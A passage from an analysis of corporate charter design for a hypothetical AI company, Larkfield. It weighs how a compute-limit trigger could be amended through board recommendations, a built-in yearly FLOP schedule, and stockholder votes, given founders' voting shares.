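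A planned amendment is harder to draft. The charter can't order the board to recommend a particular change in 2029, because under Delaware's statute directors must judge each amendment before stockholders vote on it. The charter could require the board to tell stockholders at every annual meeting whether it recommends a new figure, and why. This is an inference from Laster's treatment of the board as a gatekeeper for mergers and similar decisions.

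The founders could also write the changes in now. If they expected training efficiency to triple each year, section 9.3 could cut the fixed figure by two-thirds every January:

| From 1 January | Compute limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^25 |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 2031 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

No outsider could alter this schedule, and nobody would have to propose anything. But by 2031 the limit would be close to the EU's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, and Larkfield could train very little. If the schedule stopped after two years, the limit would stay at 1.1 × 10^24, and directors who found that too low would have a strong reason to call a vote.

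Who can win that vote depends on the share structure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If Larkfield's founders had the same share of the votes and the trigger needed only a majority, then once the board had proposed removing it, they could do so without anyone else's support. Under the two-thirds rule in section 9.9, they would also need about a third of the votes held by everyone else. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. At Larkfield, the investors whose votes the founders needed might be weighing the same missed target when they decided how to vote.
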